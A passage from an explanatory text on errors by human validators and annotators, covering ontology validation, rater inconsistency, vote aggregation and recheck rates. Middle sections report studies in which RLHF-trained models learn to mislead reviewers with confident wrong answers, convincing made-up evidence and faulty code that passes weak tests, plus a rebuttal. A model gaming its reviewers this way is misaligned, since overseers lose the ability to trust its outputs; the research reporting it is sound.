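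Mortensen and colleagues suggest sending the crowd only questions about terms that return many search results, and leaving the rest to experts. This takes advantage of the crowd's errors being predictable, but the evidence that the number of search results predicts them is mixed. SNOMED CT terms returned more results than Gene Ontology terms in ordinary searches (a median of 723,500 against 450,000) but fewer in exact-phrase searches (780 against 6,125), probably because SNOMED CT's official names are stilted.

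An expert can also have a predictable tendency that her colleagues don't share. In *Automated concept and relationship extraction for the semi-automated ontology management (SEAM) system*, five experts judged terms that a program had proposed for an ontology. Individual experts considered between 19 and 46 of the terms relevant. A program trained on only one expert's judgments would also learn how strict she was.

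### How style affects the errors people notice

The way an AI-written answer is phrased can affect whether people notice its mistakes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested this with summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions from five language models. They added hidden instructions that made the models write either cautiously or with authority. Online workers, instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked each output for several types of error.

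The researchers carefully checked about 300 of the outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the share of outputs marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Style | Marked by online workers | Marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers ranked the three styles by accuracy in the opposite order to the researchers. By the researchers' count, assertive outputs contained factual errors twice as often as cautious ones, but the workers reported errors in them less than a third as often. If the workers had missed the same share of errors in each style, their ranking would have matched the researchers'. A model trained on their accuracy judgements would learn to write in the least accurate of the three styles.

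The researchers acknowledge that their own checks are not a neutral standard. The cautious outputs contained fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The models are from 2023, so their error rates can't be used to judge current chatbots. Even so, the reversal is large, and inconsistencies between the output and the request showed the same pattern.

Overall impressions also affected the workers' judgements. When Hosking and colleagues showed them a response to a different request, the workers marked it as less factual, although being off topic doesn't make a statement false. A separate group gave each output an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusals lowered this score the most, while factual errors had much less effect. In the experiment with styles, assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68. This correlation alone doesn't prove bias, because good answers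 may sound more assertive.

### How training turns a small error into a large one

Hosking and colleagues measured reactions to a fixed set of outputs, but training a model on such reactions changes what it writes. Training with a reward model, called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), favours any kind of output that people reliably approve, including wrong answers that they reliably mistake for right ones. A reviewer's random slips don't steer the model towards any particular kind of wrong answer, because they benefit all kinds equally.

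Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, 49% are plainly wrong, and 1% are wrong but persuasive. A careful reviewer rejects every plainly wrong answer and approves 95% of the correct ones, but she also approves all the persuasive wrong ones, so her error rate is 3.5%. A careless reviewer makes random errors on 30% of all answers. Each approved answer gets a reward of 1 and each rejected answer gets 0.

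As in the previous section, training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If an answer earns an average reward of $r$ and the penalty has a weight of $\beta$, then the best possible model under that penalty produces each answer with a probability

$$\text{new probability} \propto \text{old probability} \times e^{r/\beta}$$

A smaller penalty means stronger optimisation. The share of correct answers after training is then as follows:

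| Penalty weight | Careful reviewer, 3.5% predictable errors | Careless reviewer, 30% random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 71% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 97% | 98% |
| 0.02 | 80% | almost 100% |
| 0.01 | 25% | almost 100% |

With weak optimisation, training on the careful reviewer's feedback gives better results. Stronger optimisation first removes the plainly wrong answers, then starts to replace correct answers with persuasive wrong ones, because the persuasive wrong answers earn a reward of 1 and the correct ones earn 0.95. At the lowest penalty in the table, the persuasive wrong answers that the reviewer misses make up about three-quarters of the output, up from 1% of the original answers.

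The collapse happens only if persuasive answers earn more approval than correct ones. If the careful reviewer approved every correct answer, persuasive ones would never exceed 2% of the output. Hosking and colleagues' results suggest that real reviewers can favor persuasive answers, since their workers found fewer faults in assertive text than in cautious text that was more accurate.

### An experiment with real reviewers, and a rebuttal

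Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with real people. In the first task, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. The 35 reviewers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it and write their own tests.

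For the questions, the researchers trained one model with a reward model built on people's judgements of such arguments, and another with a reward model built on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because reviewers in a pilot study had usually written only two or three simple tests.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved, before training | After | Reviewers' overall error rate, before training | After |
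|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' answers were hardly more accurate after training, but reviewers approved them 6 to 14 percentage points more often. Reviewers judged the answers poorly under these time limits even before training. In the first row, training pushed their error rate above one half, so reversing their verdicts would have made them more accurate.

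The reviewers put in at least as much effort after the models were trained as before. They used their full three minutes on the questions both times and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their made-up evidence was more convincing. Their faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the reviewer wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%.

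Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled reviewers far less often. This suggests that flaws in the reward were the cause, since optimising without them did much less harm.

A later re-examination casts doubt on whether the training was typical. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the question-answering model received only the beginning of each passage during training. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered from that text. The reward models received none of the passage. The question-answering model therefore usually could not find the right answer, and the reward model could not identify it, so training could improve little except how convincing the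 answers sounded.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, but gave both models the full passage. They also switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1 and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training instead of stagnating. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage accounts for most of the improvement. Even then, accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose, whereas it had fallen when they reran the original set-up, so the missing text doesn't fully explain the original result.

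According to the rebuttal, the original researchers defended the missing information as realistic because human reviewers often can't read everything either. This is true of many reviewers, but the original paper presented its training as standard practice and didn't mention the restriction. A developer who wanted correct answers would be unlikely to hide the passage from the model answering the questions.

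The rebuttal doesn't refute all of the evidence. Chandna and colleagues ran no new tests with human reviewers, and they retrained only one of the three models. In the programming task they found milder faults, such as the software cutting problem descriptions short in roughly a third of cases. The reviewers in the original study did approve many more wrong answers after the models were trained. But the original study can't establish how often properly configured training has this effect, or how large the effect would be. Chandna and colleagues also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions.

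### Optimisation pressure and fresh checks

Developers can optimise less hard and keep checking the outputs as the model changes. Both measures work in the invented example. A penalty weight of 0.1 leaves 97% of the answers correct. If an occasional thorough check exposes just one in ten of the persuasive wrong answers, their average reward falls from 1 to 0.9, which is less than correct answers earn, so stronger optimisation now removes the wrong answers. The checks can miss most of the errors, but they have to continue because training may produce another kind of wrong answer that passes.

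There is little evidence for limiting optimisation pressure. Wen and colleagues compared models only before and after training, so their results don't identify a safe amount of optimisation. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues described in the previous section, stronger penalties generally didn't help. But those experiments added errors to a fixed set of labels, so the model couldn't gain by finding new outputs that fooled the labeller.

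The evidence is stronger for checks that bring in new information. Training on true correctness made Wen and colleagues' models less misleading, and restoring the passages made Chandna and colleagues' model far more accurate. Part of that gain in accuracy came from the model reading the passages itself, so the result doesn't isolate the benefit of a better-informed reward.

Fresh judgements from people with the same blind spots would not be enough. The reviewers in Wen and colleagues' study judged outputs that had played no part in training the models, and they were still fooled. Developers who spot-check a few outputs by eye may be fooled in the same way. The full set of tests, which averaged 34 per problem, was a better check on the programs, but the training reward used only two of them.

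## Inconsistent answers and what they reveal

Inconsistency is easier to find than a shared blind spot, which is hard to detect without an answer key or a better-informed reviewer. Anyone can ask a validator the same question twice and compare the answers. Interpreting the comparison is harder, partly because "inconsistency" can mean that one person answers the same question differently on two occasions, that two people disagree, or that one person gives several answers that cannot all be true.

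### How often each kind occurs

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test of whether people repeat their own answers. Participants compared two chatbot replies to queries from their own ChatGPT history. The chatbot had stored facts about the participant when writing one reply but not the other. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 51 cases, or 68%. The rate was 74% where they had first called a reply "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". A switch to "about the same" counts as a change, so complete reversals may have been rarer. With only 75 comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be between 57% and 79%.

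Rewording a question can also change the answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues tested this in a position paper, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026). They used data from *PluriHarms* (2026), in which US raters scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. For three pairs of prompts that a single researcher judged equivalent, 71% of the paired scores were within 15 points, but 17% were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same plan. The equivalence of at least one pair is debatable, because only one of its prompts asks for "detailed steps".

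Ghafouri and colleagues also report that scores conflicted in 20% of 683 pairs from PRISM, a data set of people's ratings of chatbot replies. They give a figure of 55% of 43,933 pairs in an appendix, using the same similarity threshold. Neither figure measures how often people contradict themselves. Of the 135 conflicting pairs with identical prompts, only 65 also had identical replies, and scoring different replies differently isn't inconsistent. In 44 of those 65, the replies also came from the same model. These 44 are real contradictions, but the researchers selected them because the scores differed, so they don't show how often contradictions occur.

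Disagreement between experts is easier to measure. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. On average, two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Agreement beyond chance, measured by kappa, was higher on law and regulation (0.50) than on the arts (0.35). In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), online workers agreed with the existing labels in HH-RLHF, a popular preference data set, only 56.1% of the time.

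Raters can disagree with one another even when their own answers are consistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored the similarity of pairs of AI responses on a five-point scale and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. Their scores changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. But agreement between raters about similarity of meaning was 0.33 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The raters seem to have had stable standards that differed from person to person.

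The standard example of contradictory answers is a cycle, in which someone prefers reply A to B, B to C, and C to A. Counting cycles requires one person to judge all three pairs, which ordinary preference collection seldom involves, so measured rates for AI feedback are hard to find. The PluriHarms data offer a rough substitute. In four pairs of prompts, the researchers judged one prompt clearly more harmful than the other, yet 31 of 392 paired ratings (8%) were more than 15 points lower for the more harmful prompt. One rater gave 100 to a description of children tormenting a stray cat and 6 to a more graphic version in which they abuse it for days.

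Pooled data can contain cycles even when each person's answers are consistent. Suppose three people rank the replies A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each ranking is coherent, but two people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

### Consistently wrong, or undecided for good reason

If every question has one right answer and a validator slips at random with probability $e$, she changes her answer when asked the same question again if exactly one of the two answers is a slip. This happens with probability $2e(1-e)$. For three replies with a true order, her pairwise choices form a cycle with probability $e(1-e)$.

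| Validator | Wrong answers | Answers that change on a repeat | Sets of three replies that form a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips at random | 10% | 18% | 9% |
| Slips at random | 20% | 32% | 16% |
| Slips at random | 30% | 42% | 21% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Always prefers the longer reply, which is worse 30% of the time | 30% | 0% | 0% |

The last validator would pass any consistency test, although she is wrong as often as the one who slips 30% of the time. Even someone who guesses every answer avoids a cycle three times out of four. Consistency checks therefore miss all systematic errors and many random ones.

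The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* changed 32% of their answers, which corresponds to a 20% error rate in the table. But they were judging which reply they would rather receive, so there may have been no right answer. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a PRISM rater who scored a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The answer could fairly be called balanced or evasive, and a competent person might judge it differently on different days.

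Psychologists call such judgements constructed preferences, because people assemble them from whatever seems relevant at the time. Survey researchers have long known that people also answer questions on which they have no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of the 44 PRISM contradictions came from raters with no opinion, including one who scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They classified another 14 as constructed preferences, four as confusion about the task and one as a real but unsettled view. The researchers based these categories on their reading of the content and did not ask the raters what they had been thinking.

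They also point out that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will answer consistently but won't measure what the developers intended.

People may not notice when someone else reverses their judgement. Wu asked 50 online workers to choose the better of two AI responses and then explain the choice. On 200 occasions, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected, labelled as the one they had selected. They failed to object 91% of the time. The original choices weren't necessarily arbitrary. The page no longer showed the responses side by side, so someone who had chosen for a good reason could forget the wording and miss the swap. Some of the explanations matched the response the worker had originally chosen.

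An expert can be consistent in one part of a task and inconsistent in another. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled what each segment does in the story, then repeated the work months later. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. A single consistency score would not show which of those judgements was dependable.

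### Asking people to judge their own answers again

A second look can help separate mistakes from reasonable differences if people also give reasons for their answers. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried this in *VARIERR NLI* on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 items, using more than one label per item if they wished, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label. At least a month later, each annotator judged whether every explanation, including their own, made sense for its label, without seeing who had written it.

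The annotators re-approved 88.6% of their own 1,933 explanations. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if none of the people who gave it still stood by their explanation. If two or more different labels for the same item pass this test, they count as legitimate variation.

In one item, the passage says that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents. The statement to be judged is that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators answered "neither" because the passage gives only the lower end of the price, and everyone accepted that explanation. Another annotator answered "contradiction" because 5 or 6 cents is not $5, but rejected their own explanation on rereading it, although two colleagues still thought it made sense.

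The items had an average of 1.76 different labels each before the second round and 1.50 after it, so most of the variation remained. Agreement between the annotators rose from 0.35 to 0.50 on a version of Krippendorff's alpha. Some of the disagreement had been error, but annotators often still disagreed after reconsidering their answers. The items came from a set chosen because earlier labellers had disagreed, so ordinary data would probably contain less variation.

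Weber-Genzel and colleagues write that annotators identified errors in 37.6% of the items, or 188. But by their own definition only 129 labels were errors, so at most 26% of the items can contain one. The 188 are presumably the items in which someone withdrew at least one explanation, but a label isn't an error if another annotator did not withdraw their explanation for it.

The method can count valid answers as errors, because annotators saw their colleagues' reasoning before they judged their own and might have withdrawn an answer because they were persuaded. It can also miss errors, since an annotator who misunderstood a passage both times would approve the mistake. Colleagues' judgements are a useful second check. When the researchers ranked the labels by how many other annotators approved them, 47 of the 100 most suspect labels were errors. Ranking by the votes of 100 crowd workers found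 35, and a random choice would have found about 15.

### Why an inconsistent expert can still teach a system

Suppose a clinician is unsure how to weigh a patient's test scores and gives slightly different verdicts on similar cases. A simple formula fitted to her verdicts captures how she weighs the scores on average and applies those weights the same way every time. Researchers call this *judgemental bootstrapping*. The formula often predicts the truth better than the clinician does, even though her verdicts were its only training data.

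*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) tested this on 29 clinical psychologists who judged from personality-test scores whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic. Their judgements had an average correlation of 0.28 with the actual diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for formulas fitted to those judgements. *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* (Camerer, 1981) concluded that such formulas give a slight improvement under almost any realistic conditions. *Determinants of Linear Judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2008) pooled lens-model results from 249 task settings and also found that replacing people with models of their own judgements usually improves accuracy.

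The *lens model* explains why. In its simple form, an expert's accuracy (the correlation between her judgements and the truth) is

$$\text{accuracy} = G \times R_e \times R_s$$

$R_e$ measures how well the best possible linear formula predicts the truth from the available information. $G$ measures how closely the formula fitted to the expert's judgements agrees with that best formula, and so whether she weighs the information correctly. $R_s$ is her consistency, measured as the correlation between her judgements and the formula fitted to them. The fitted formula applies her weights the same way every time, so its accuracy is $G \times R_e$.

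With $G = 0.9$ and $R_e = R_s = 0.7$, the expert scores $0.9 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.44$ and the formula scores $0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.63$. She knows how to weigh the evidence, and the formula removes the random variation in her judgements. Averaging many labels offsets random errors in training data in the same way.

The simple equation leaves out anything the expert knows that a linear formula can't express. The full version adds a term for it:

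$$\text{accuracy} = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

$C$ is the correlation between the part of the expert's judgements that her formula doesn't predict and the part of the truth that the best formula doesn't predict. It is high when she has good reason to depart from her usual weights, for example because she noticed something about a patient that isn't in the test scores. In the example above, the extra term is $0.51\,C$, so she is more accurate than her own formula if $C$ is greater than about 0.37.

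Asking the same questions twice can show whether this is a risk. If her departures from the formula are pure noise, an $R_s$ of 0.7 means her first and second answers should correlate at about $0.7^2 = 0.49$. If the correlation is 0.8, she departs from the formula in the same way each time. She may be using extra knowledge or repeating a mistake, and the only way to find out which is to compare her answers with the truth.

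Bootstrapping also can't repair a low $G$. A formula fitted to a validator who always prefers longer replies would also score longer replies higher. In Goldberg's data, a formula fitted to the true diagnoses reached 0.46, compared with 0.31 for the formulas fitted to the psychologists. Bootstrapping may also fail when there are too few judgements to estimate the weights, or when conditions change and the old weights no longer apply.

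A model trained on experts' labels could match an individual expert more often than two experts match each other. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* instead treats its experts' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper limit on how well such a model can predict their labels. Suppose that each pair of reports has one answer that each expert gives with probability $a$, independently of the others. Two experts then agree with probability $a^2 + (1-a)^2$, which is 71.4% when $a$ is about 83%. A model that always gave the shared answer would therefore match an individual expert about 83% of the time. The same assumption predicts that all three experts agree on 57% of the pairs, close to the observed 57.8%.

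*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* includes a simple weighted model of 12 features that resembles a bootstrapping formula. It correctly predicted 72.8% of the strong preferences of people it had not been trained on, about as often as people repeated their own strong preferences (73.9%). Its accuracy can only be measured against choices that people might reverse three days later, so the result doesn't show that the model is a better guide to what people want than their own judgment.

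Averaging labels works only if each one is a noisy sample of the same underlying preference, a condition that *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) states explicitly. If raters' states shift during the work in a way that changes what they favour, more labels give a precise average of different preferences.

It also matters whether people choose inconsistently between similar replies or consistently pick the worse one. Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest differences in score, which nearly destroyed the signal in two reward models. Swapping the 30% with the largest differences left it largely intact. Human inconsistency also seems to concentrate on close calls, but it should do less damage than Wu's swaps, which were a systematic error because every label was reversed. Someone who can't decide between two similar replies will choose each about half the time,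 so her labels roughly cancel out.

### Does removing inconsistent raters change the result?

The best-known recent argument that inconsistency does more than add noise comes from Ghafouri and colleagues. They report in their abstract that filtering out highly inconsistent raters changes the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100, but the details support a weaker claim.

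The changed verdicts come from repeatedly drawing five PluriHarms raters and recording whether the majority scored a prompt above 50. Compared with draws from all raters, draws from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and draws from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The appendix gives only these counts. Seventeen prompts would be 18.6% of a set of about 91 but 11% of a set of 150. With 150 prompts, reaching about 18.6% would require adding the two counts, which would include changes caused by keeping only the inconsistent raters. The count of 17 is therefore safer to cite than 18.6%. It also comes from removing half the raters, although the paper's discussion describes this as removing "only the most inconsistent annotators". The appendix doesn't report how many verdicts change when a random half is removed.

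The 13 points are the difference between the two halves. If the halves contributed equal numbers of ratings, the overall average is midway between them, so removing the less consistent half would raise the average by only about 6.6 points.

The larger problem is how the researchers define inconsistency. PluriHarms raters didn't score the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much each person's scores varied across different prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, and divided this by the variation across random sets of prompts. A rater who gives every self-harm prompt the same high score looks very consistent, while one who distinguishes a worried question from a request for encouragement looks less so and may get the same ratio as someone who scores at random. The ratio also varied far more between themes than between people (a variance of 0.036 against 0.008), as one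 would expect if some themes contain a wider range of prompts.

Their finding that "consistent" raters are stricter may therefore mean that people who judge by topic give higher harm scores than people who judge prompt by prompt. That difference would still matter to a developer, because the choice of raters changes what the model learns to refuse. But the finding doesn't establish that the stricter verdicts are better, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown whether filtering improves a reward model. *PluriHarms* itself treats disagreement about harm as legitimate, which is another reason, besides the cost, to hesitate before discarding half the raters.

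### Giving less weight to doubtful labels

A gentler option is to keep the raters and adjust how much their labels count. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, presented such a method at the machine-learning conference ICML under the name Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). Like RE-PO, it estimates each annotator's reliability together with which reply is probably better. It drops pairs that it estimates to be ties. It then gives each remaining pair a weight that depends on how far the reliable annotators agree. If $P$ is the reliability-weighted share of votes for one reply, the weight is

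$$w = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 + \tanh(1 - H)\bigr), \qquad H = -P\log_2 P - (1-P)\log_2(1-P)$$

$H$ is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split. With five equally reliable annotators, RGPO gives a unanimous pair a weight of 0.88 and a pair split three to two a weight of 0.51, so it still learns from contested pairs more than half as strongly as from unanimous ones.

Dropping ties and re-estimating the labels probably matters more than the weights. On MultiPref, a data set of 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, RGPO classified 29% of the pairs as ties, compared with 12% under a simple average of the votes. Huang and colleagues also tested each part alone with Llama-3-8B. Ordinary DPO won 43.7% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a test with difficult user requests, and full RGPO won 46.6%. RGPO won 45.4% without the weights, and 42.5% with the weights but without the reliability estimates, slightly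 worse than DPO.

Across two data sets, two models, three training methods and three scores, RGPO improved 32 of the 36 results and worsened four. Fifteen of the improvements were statistically significant. The largest improvement was on HelpSteer2, one of the two data sets, where ordinary training with a method called SimPO reduced Llama's Arena-Hard score to 6.1% and RGPO raised it to 26.1%. But Llama had scored 36.9% before any preference training, so on that test the developers would have done better not to use the feedback.

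The HelpSteer2 data don't identify annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of annotations as if it were one person. They also tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters. More fundamentally, RGPO assumes one underlying preference for each pair, so someone who consistently holds a defensible minority view will look unreliable.

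## What it costs to demand consistency

RGPO and similar methods accept inconsistent answers and adjust for them afterwards. An operator can instead require agreement before using an answer, by repeating the question, holding a vote or enforcing a logical rule. Repeating questions leaves fewer judgements for other items, and filtering discards judgements already made.

### Three ways to spend 3,000 judgements

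Suppose an operator can afford 3,000 judgements from validators who each err on 30% of items, independently of one another. One option is to get a single answer on each of 3,000 items. Another is to ask three people about each of 1,000 items and follow the majority, which is wrong with probability

$$3(0.3)^2(0.7) + 0.3^3 = 21.6\%$$

The strictest option is to accept only unanimous verdicts. Three validators are unanimously correct on 34.3% of items and unanimously wrong on 2.7%, so they settle 370 of the 1,000 items, with an error rate of 2.7/37, or 7.3%.

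If the answers are used to train a model, $n$ labels with a random error rate $e$ are worth about $n(1-2e)^2$ clean labels, as explained earlier.

| Use of the 3,000 judgements | Items settled | Error rate | Wrong answers | Worth in clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per item | 3,000 | 30% | 900 | 480 |
| Majority of three | 1,000 | 21.6% | 216 | 323 |
| Unanimity of three | 370 | 7.3% | 27 | 270 |

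The cleanest set of labels is worth the least for training because it is the smallest. Part of the loss is avoidable. When three validators split two to one, the majority is right 70% of the time, as often as a single answer. Requiring unanimity discards the 630 split items, while a plain majority vote gives them the same weight as unanimous ones. Weighting the two groups by their reliability raises the value to 371 clean labels. Asking the third person only if the first two disagree cuts the average to 2.42 judgements per item, so the budget covers 1,240 items. Under a plain majority vote, these are worth 400 clean labels. Both values are still below 480.

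Under this model, single answers beat a vote of three at any error rate below one half. If each validator is right with probability $q$, the vote multiplies the average signal by $1+2q(1-q)$, which is 1.42 here and never more than 1.5. Labelling three times as many items has the same effect as multiplying the signal by $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73. Dorner and Hardt (2024) make this comparison for test sets in *Don't Label Twice* and prove that it extends to larger panels.

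The ranking can change when each verdict is final, as it often is in ontology matching. Suppose there are 3,000 uncertain mappings and a program decides any that the validators leave open. The table gives the number of wrong decisions for two such programs, assuming that each program's mistakes are unrelated to the validators'.

| Use of the 3,000 judgements | Program errs on 25% | Program errs on 40% |
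|---|---|---|
| No validators | 750 | 1,200 |
| One answer per item | 900 | 900 |
| Majority of three | 716 | 1,016 |
| Unanimity of three | 685 | 1,079 |

With the more accurate program, using single answers from validators does harm, because the validators make mistakes more often than the program does. Having the same validators vote helps, because the vote is wrong less often than the program. With the less accurate program, it is better to get a single, less reliable answer on every item than a vote on only a third of them. Single answers become the better choice when the program's error rate rises above about 34%.

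Unanimity makes most sense when a wrong mapping does much more harm than a missing one. Someone linking clinical vocabularies might leave out every unsettled mapping, accepting 2,630 items without a verdict to keep mistakes down to 27. Li and colleagues mention a rule that Cruz and others proposed in 2009, which requires all users to agree.

Repetition also has little downside when there are no more items to label. LogMap's 259 uncertain mappings between mouse and human anatomy would use less than a tenth of this budget, and the remaining judgements could only be second opinions.

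### Voting on shared mistakes

In the calculations above, validators err independently, which is the best case for voting. Each row below keeps the average error rate at 30% but distributes the errors differently.

| Pattern of errors | Majority of 3 wrong | Majority of 25 wrong | Items on which 3 agree | Unanimous verdicts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent slips on all items | 21.6% | 1.7% | 37% | 7% |
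| Everyone wrong on 20% of items, independent slips on 12.5% of the rest | 23.4% | 20% | 74% | 27% |
| Each validator wrong 60% of the time on half the items, never on the rest | 32.4% | 42% | 64% | 17% |
| Everyone wrong on the same 30% of items | 30% | 30% | 100% | 30% |

In the second row, a panel of 25 lowers the error rate by 10 points instead of 28. A unanimous verdict is wrong 27% of the time, barely less often than a single answer, so unanimity loses nearly all its benefit. Yet the validators agree twice as often as in the first row, so an operator who judged the panel by how often it agrees would think it had improved. In the third row, voting raises the error rate because the majority is usually wrong on the hard items.

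Asking the same expert again helps even less than asking a colleague. It can catch slips but not gaps in the expert's knowledge, and Li and colleagues expect a smaller gain because it adds no second point of view. Each recheck still takes as much of the expert's time as a new question.

A majority vote can also be less accurate than its best member. *Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) shows when this happens for three independent labellers of unequal skill. By its formula, three people who err 20%, 30% and 40% of the time produce a majority that errs 21.2% of the time, which is slightly worse than the best of them working alone and takes three times the labour.

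### How often to recheck

*Quality-Based Model For Effective and Robust Multi-User Pay-As-You-Go Ontology Matching* (Cruz, Palmonari and colleagues, 2016) reports the most detailed measurements of repeated checks in ontology matching. The program it describes applies each answer as soon as it arrives. It may later show the same mapping to other people, but never to the same person twice, and it closes the mapping once three people agree on a verdict.

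The *revalidation rate* is the share of questions about mappings that someone has already judged. For new questions, the program prioritises mappings on which its matching algorithms disagree or give middling scores. For rechecks, it prioritises mappings with close votes and those that are alternatives to other mappings for the same concept.

Cruz and colleagues define *robustness* as

$$\text{robustness} = \frac{F\text{-measure with validator errors}}{F\text{-measure without validator errors}}$$

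for the same program settings and the same number of questions. They simulated ten users and tried revalidation rates from 0 to 50% and error rates from 0 to 25%, running each combination 20 times. The main test matched two ontologies of bibliographic terms, starting from an automatic F-measure of 0.73. The table gives the gain in F-measure added up over the run, so it rewards early improvement as well as a good final result. The program can also adjust the scores of similar mappings after each answer, but that option was off in these runs.

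| Revalidation rate | No errors | 5% errors | 10% errors | 15% errors | 20% errors | 25% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.6 | 5.6 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 6.0 | 5.3 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 5.5 | 5.1 | 4.3 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 5.2 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| 40% | 4.6 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 4.1 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.2 |

When users make no mistakes, using half the questions for rechecks reduces the cumulative gain by 38%. At a 10% error rate, a revalidation rate of 30% does about as well as no revalidation. It does better at a 15% error rate, and at 25% it more than doubles the gain, from 1.6 to 3.4. Cruz and colleagues recommend 30% when the error rate is unknown. On this table, that is a sensible hedge because it loses about a fifth of the gain if users make no mistakes and has the best score in each of the last three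 columns.

Rechecking looks even better by their measure of robustness. At a 25% error rate, average robustness rises from 0.89 with no rechecks to 0.98 when half of the questions are rechecks. But robustness compares a setting only with its own error-free result, which is much lower with so many rechecks. Even a program that ignored its users would have a robustness of 1, because their errors wouldn't affect it.

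The other three pairs of ontologies started with F-measures between 0.86 and 0.93, which left less to correct. On one of them, the automatic result contained six wrong mappings and lacked two correct ones. With 10% errors and a 20% revalidation rate, the F-measure was four points above the automatic result after 25 questions, one point above after 50 and one point below after 100. The break-even rule from the earlier section explains this decline. As users correct the program's few mistakes, the share of mistakes among the remaining mappings falls below the users' own error rate, and further questions introduce more mistakes than they fix. Cruz and colleagues suggest starting with few rechecks and increasing the rate later, or sooner if users err more often. Stopping earlier would also help and save labour.

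They also compared their method, which uses each answer immediately, with one that collects five votes on a mapping before acting on it. On the first pair, immediate use improved results faster in every setting except the one with 25% errors and no rechecks. On the other three pairs, with 10% errors, collecting five votes had raised the F-measure by five points on each pair after 100 questions, while immediate use had changed it by between −2 and +2 points.

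The simulation assumed that the five-vote majority was always right. This is nearly true at a 10% error rate, where a majority of independent voters would be wrong about 1% of the time, but at a 25% error rate it would be wrong about 10% of the time. All of these figures are also favourable to rechecking because the simulated users made independent mistakes, and neither method would correct misconceptions that users share.

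### More items or cleaner labels

The 480-to-323 comparison assumes that unlabelled items are free. Often they are not: somebody has to take the photograph, run the medical test or prepare the document before anyone can label it. If preparing an item costs as much as $\rho$ judgements, a single-label item costs $\rho+1$ and an item with three labels costs $\rho+3$. At a 30% error rate, the two options break even when

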